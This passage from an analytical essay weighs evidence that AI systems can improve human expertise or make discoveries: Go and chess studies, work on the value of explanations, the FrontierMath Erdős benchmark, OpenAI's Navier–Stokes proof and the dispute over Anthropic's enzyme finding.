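The grandmasters also had only AlphaZero's examples to learn from, without any explanation, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Someone can apparently learn to use an idea that neither the teacher nor the student can put into words. Human chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, but in most sciences an expert would want to know what the idea was before relying on it.

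### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a much larger sample, but the evidence is observational. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and they were more strongly associated with good play than earlier new moves.

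Professionals have to play without a program's help, so any improvement came from what they knew or how they thought. That makes this closer to a transfer test than most studies of people working with AI. But there was no control group of professionals without Go programs. Because the improvement coincided with the programs' arrival, it is hard to attribute to slow trends such as better coaching, but something else that happened in the same years could also explain it. Comparing players who got access to strong programs early with those who got it later would provide better evidence.

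When a program grades human moves, memorisation can also look like understanding. A professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would get better marks from a similar program, even if she did not know why the moves worked. Some of them would count as novel because no person had played them before. Researchers could distinguish memorisation from understanding by checking how well players do after an opponent leaves the memorised line, or in late-game positions that nobody could have prepared. Someone who had only memorised moves would lose her advantage there.

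### What an explanation is worth

Studies of this kind need a way to measure how large an improvement is. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. In one example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. Taking one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not taking one scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5.

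Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Someone who knows only this should biopsy no one, for an average score of 0.50, because biopsying everyone would score 0.40. A perfect reasoner who sees the patients' scans chooses 40 patients to biopsy, 36 of whom have the disease, and leaves the other 60 alone. This scores (36 + 60 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.66. Doctors who see the scans and an AI system's prediction also choose 40 patients, but only 28 of them have the disease. When the doctors also see an explanation of the prediction, the number rises to 31.

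| Who decides, and with what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anyone sensible, without the scans | 0.50 |
| Doctors with the scans and the prediction | 0.58 |
| The same doctors with the explanation too | 0.61 |
| A perfect reasoner with the scans | 0.66 |

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which are differences between these scores:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case, 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. If it is tiny, no explanation can help much, and there is little point in running the experiment.
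- The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that people's own decisions don't already capture, 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement people actually make when they get the explanation, 0.61 − 0.58 = 0.03.

In this example, the doctors gain three of the eight points they had been missing after seeing the explanation. If a report gave only the three-point gain, readers could not tell whether the explanation was poor or the doctors had already almost mastered the task.

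Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation can't help the perfect reasoner. The system computes it from the scan and its own prediction, so it adds no information about the patient beyond what those two contain. It helps doctors only because they don't extract all the information in the scan themselves. The perfect reasoner is an extreme standard, however, because it already knows how every pattern in a scan relates to the disease. When an AI system finds a pattern that no radiologist has noticed, radiologists could learn from it how that pattern relates to the disease.

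The behavioural value measures the decisions people make while they can see the explanation. To turn it into a transfer test, researchers would remove the explanation and score the doctors on new patients. If the doctors' scores fell back to 0.58, they would have used the explanation without learning from it.

Any such value also depends on which decision the researchers choose. A sailor with a good tide table gains nothing from Newton's theory when deciding what time to leave harbour tomorrow. Guo and colleagues suggest evaluating an explanation over a whole class of decisions when it isn't clear which one matters. This helps, but every decision still needs a true state that someone can eventually check, which rules out most conceptual questions.

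A reanalysis of an earlier experiment shows how easily researchers can overestimate how much an explanation helps. People had to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Researchers who compared the explanation only with no highlighting would have attributed all 10 points to it.

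### Satisfaction without learning

Many researchers evaluate explanations by asking people whether they liked them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether such ratings would reveal that an explanation was empty. They recruited people online to practise two basic chess tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). When someone made a mistake, the program recommended the right move. One group got no explanation, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests the evaluation method, not an AI system's ability to explain.

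Everyone then solved new puzzles alone. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds got 0.129.

| Explanations during practice | Average score in practice | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The group given empty explanations did best during practice but worst in the unaided test, where its average was equivalent to taking 48 seconds over the two moves instead of 30. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how much they thought the program had explained. A survey alone would not have revealed the difference between the useful explanations and the empty ones.

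The test scores are less conclusive than they may seem. People given useful explanations scored significantly better than those given empty ones, but not significantly better than those given none. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the test puzzles because people hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Many of the discarded attempts may have been by the people who had learned least. The researchers had also expected people to find empty explanations more satisfying than none, but they didn't. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

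Professionals might be better than casual chess players at noticing an empty explanation, but they too can prefer something other than what helps them most. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers of sleep recordings to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing conditions such as sleep apnoea. The scorers worked alone, with an AI system that showed only its marks, or with a transparent version that also showed which recorded signals had contributed to each mark. They received the AI's help either from the start or as a check after finishing their own scoring.

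The scorers did significantly better with the system's help than alone, judged by the clinical standard it had learned from. That comparison favours the system, which is one reason Kraft and colleagues also used a second standard based on the consensus of several scorers. When scorers used the system as a final check, they were about 30% better at finding individual arousals with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Checking at the end also improved the total counts, but most scorers preferred having help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

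These comparisons show that transparent help can improve experts' work while they have it, but not whether the scorers learned anything about arousals. Experienced people may also have the least to gain from explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Susanne Gaube and her colleagues in which explanations of AI advice helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. Researchers could test for learning by having sleep scorers score new recordings alone before and after a few weeks with the transparent system, and having a second group do the same with the opaque version. Both groups would get the same practice and marks from the system, so if the first group improved more, the explanations would be the likely reason.

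## The record of AI discoveries outside tests

In 2026, AI companies announced discoveries including solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and a strange pattern in the DNA of viruses. If the claims are right, they are the most direct evidence so far that AI can go beyond what experts know, because no expert had published the answers.

Announcements of AI discoveries resemble case reports in medicine. A report of a patient whose tumour vanished after a new treatment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the treatment caused it. A reader can ask whether a claimed discovery is correct, whether it is new, who supplied the key idea, and whether it changed how experts understand the subject. Mathematics is the easiest place to start, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

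### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open in August 2026. AI systems had already solved some, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom chose the open problems he thought hardest and most interesting, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

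*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. To solve a conjecture, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

The team then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five.

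| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. If a company had made the same attempts and published only its cheapest success on each problem, readers would have seen five important problems solved for a total of $1,586, less than 1% of the full cost. They wouldn't have heard about the 172 failed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures.

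The score of two out of 68 is the right one for comparing the five models, since they all had the same chance. The five solutions are better evidence of what Astra can do when someone spends more. Even five may be an underestimate, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an earlier AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the argument relied on.

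The human baseline is unusually strong, because Astra solved problems that people had failed to solve since 1931 (problem 1) and 1962 (problem 548). But the comparison favours AI systems, because a problem gets onto the list only if people haven't solved it. The human score therefore starts at zero, and any success by an AI system looks like an advantage. It would be fairer to count how many of the 68 problems each side solves from August 2026 onwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October, and credits many of the solutions to a single release by OpenAI. The 17 include the problems that Astra solved in Epoch AI's own attempts, but only solutions from the fixed-budget runs count towards a model's score.

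### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The Leiden Declaration's warning about computer-checkable proofs applies here because a formal statement may not match the question mathematicians were asking. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation of a conjecture about differences could be trivially true or false.

Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. The checking software also guards against cheating, such as redefining a term to make a conjecture trivial.

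Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Problem 741, which isn't among the 68, concerns the *density* of sets of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to some limit that belong to the set, as the limit grows. This share doesn't always approach a single value. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999, 9% of those up to 9,999, and 91% again of those up to 99,999. This set has an upper density of about 91% and a lower density of about 9%, but no exact density.

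Adamczewski and Bloom describe an attempt by Tsoukalas and colleagues to solve this Erdős problem with an AI agent. For one part, the agent disproved the version about exact density and proved the version about upper density. The version about lower density remains open. A computer can check both proofs, but it can't determine which version Erdős had in mind.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The best-known claim of the year raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. The problem is whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize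 Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer, thinner and faster until this happens, although its energy stays finite.

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof along with the written one, which is strong evidence that the proof is correct. But in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper "on the human side". The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

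The published documents also narrow the headline claim, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Versions A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D say that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D. A could still be true, so nobody yet knows whether a fluid can break down with no outside force on it.

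It is harder to say who supplied the key idea. OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier problems, showing that an unforced fluid with no viscosity, the kind the Euler equations describe, can break down.

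The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Science News reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated that running so many agents cost millions of dollars.

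On this account, the agents found the vortex, while people chose the problem, decided where to concentrate the effort and moved ideas between groups. The rumour that someone had solved the problem also helped, because it strongly suggested that a solution was within reach. A test that asks a system for a better theory of gravity gives a similar hint.

The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up its problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem.

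OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It adds that the proofs differ, and that its own Euler result concerns an unforced fluid. The reply is less reassuring about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's result also uses a force, but the official wording of versions C and D already includes one, so the agents didn't need a tip to try it. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out. Outsiders have little hope of ruling it out if the developer can't.

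### How much was new

A correct proof can still take most of its ideas from other people's work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts who went through the nearly 250-page paper disagreed, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People had therefore supplied more of the ideas than OpenAI's announcement suggested, though this doesn't mean that anyone had already proved the two theorems.

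Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao describes novelty as a spectrum. At one end a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other it combines known techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. Choosing open problems rules out copying a complete solution, but it doesn't guarantee a significant new idea, since even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

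Experts need time to decide where a result falls on this spectrum, and the number of results is growing quickly. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the others could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check whether those are correct as well as original. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private. In its second round, two or three expert referees read each of 39 submissions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reviews.

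### What mathematicians learned from the proofs

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued that proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. He said mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, instead of how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn this from a long list of checked cases. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

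Astra's solution to problem 1 is partly like this. Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set can be if no two different groups of its members have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The lowest fraction anyone had achieved was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if the set is large enough. But you can't tell from the proof how large the set has to be to bring the fraction below, for example, 0.1.

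Bloom thinks a little more work would probably fix this. While trying to understand the argument, he rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural. He was turning a correct proof into something mathematicians could use. Chemists did much the same when they recognised a familiar process in a computer's odd structure for ammonia.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof of problem 548 surprisingly short and elegant, so experts should be able to absorb it quickly. The proof counts the ways to order a network's points to show that a network with enough connections must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take time. For problem 126, Astra found what seem to be three different proofs, each giving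 a much stronger result than Erdős had asked for.

These verdicts are early. Bloom says that nobody has yet properly "digested" the proofs, and his informal explanations are placeholders until experts write proper papers. If experts used a proof's ideas to solve other problems, which is a kind of transfer test, that would be a fair sign that the proof had changed how they understand the subject. The one claim of this sort is in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which says that an AI disproof OpenAI released in May has already inspired further work in both fields. If mathematicians did that work themselves, it is better evidence of insight than many more certified theorems would be.

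Fast proofs could slow understanding down. In his response to the Navier–Stokes announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Tao warns that a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its full potential, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field. He thought it still had interesting questions, but his papers were hard to learn from, and people thought he was solving everything that was left. He later put more effort into sharing his way of thinking about another subject, and many others joined him in working on it. An AI system that produces hundreds of proofs in a month could drive mathematicians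 out of many fields at once, unless someone also explains the proofs.

Solving problems is also only part of research, and people had already supplied every question in the Erdős benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to come up with the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it.

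### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no proof checker, so the answers to all four questions depend on experiments and on people's accounts of what they did. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA.

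Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme from a jumbo phage, a large virus that infects bacteria. The agent recognised that the repeats resembled CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

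The modest version of the claim seems to be correct. The repeats exist, and Anthropic's laboratory found that they produce a series of short RNA molecules, as CRISPR's repeats do. But nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that the preliminary results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing.

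According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic said that earlier studies had found the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein beside it. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

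Mestre says he came across the enzymes, which his group calls "jumbotrons", in 2022 and has studied them with colleagues for four years. He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes, and he says his group identified the repeats and the extra protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group hadn't published this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had discussed the work with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about these systems. If they are right, specialists already knew about ART, though it was new to the scientific literature.

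Mestre also questions whether Claude found the systems by itself. He had used Claude heavily in his own research and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons with it. Claude's agents retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. His group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had told Claude about the analysis. He finds it hard to believe that the agents spotted such rare systems so quickly, and worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he had shared.

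Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research, but they don't show that his work influenced Anthropic's result. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence of such influence. Mestre says he can't be sure, that "coincidences happen" and that everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things.

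Both sides may be telling the truth. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same kind of enzyme could easily find the same repeats, and then choose the same experiment to test whether the virus uses them. Even so, the suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts, so outsiders can't check its account.

Anthropic could publish those prompts along with the agents' full records. It could also rerun the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats, or ask the current model, without any database, for details that appear only in Mestre's drafts. A correct answer would be strong evidence of leakage, but a failure would prove less, since a text can influence a model's output even if the model can't reproduce it.

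If Claude did work independently, it found in less than a day something that specialists had spent years on. That would be a large advantage in speed, but it wouldn't show that Claude understands these enzymes better than Mestre does, because he says his group already knew everything Claude reported about the repeats.

### Which results reach the public

A record of real discoveries can show what a controlled test can't. In a test with a hidden answer, a system can at best match what someone already knows. Independent testers also couldn't have afforded to run 10,000 agents at once to see what they can do together. A single real example is enough to establish that AI can make highly significant contributions, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls announced results in mathematics an existence proof of this.

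An existence proof doesn't show how often the systems fail. Tao complained in his lecture that companies announce successes but not failures. OpenAI described its ten results of August as "a selection", and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison remarked at the time that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The announcement is consistent with the company having tried 20 problems, which would make Astra an astonishing mathematician, or 2,000, which would make it an occasionally lucky one. Kirgis and colleagues published two AI-written papers that reviewers had rejected, which a company trying to sell its model has little reason to do.

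The Navier–Stokes account is better in this respect, since OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the number at six, so the company solved one in six. But the researchers took agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, which means one in six isn't a clean success rate.

Human help is harder to measure than failures. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about equations built from powers and products, and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculation, but that doesn't show how much of the idea was his. He is an expert who would know which attempts to abandon and what to ask next, and an amateur using the same prompts might have got nowhere. Disputes like Mestre's may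 make human help even harder to trace. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished work, and Mestre is already moving his projects from Claude to other models.

The record is also heavily skewed towards subjects in which a company can prove its claims. A proof checked in Lean settles most arguments about whether a theorem is true, and a laboratory can test whether a stretch of DNA produces the RNA it is supposed to. If a company's system worked out why the Roman Republic fell, the company would have no similar evidence to publish. The lack of announced discoveries in history or philosophy is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems have made none.
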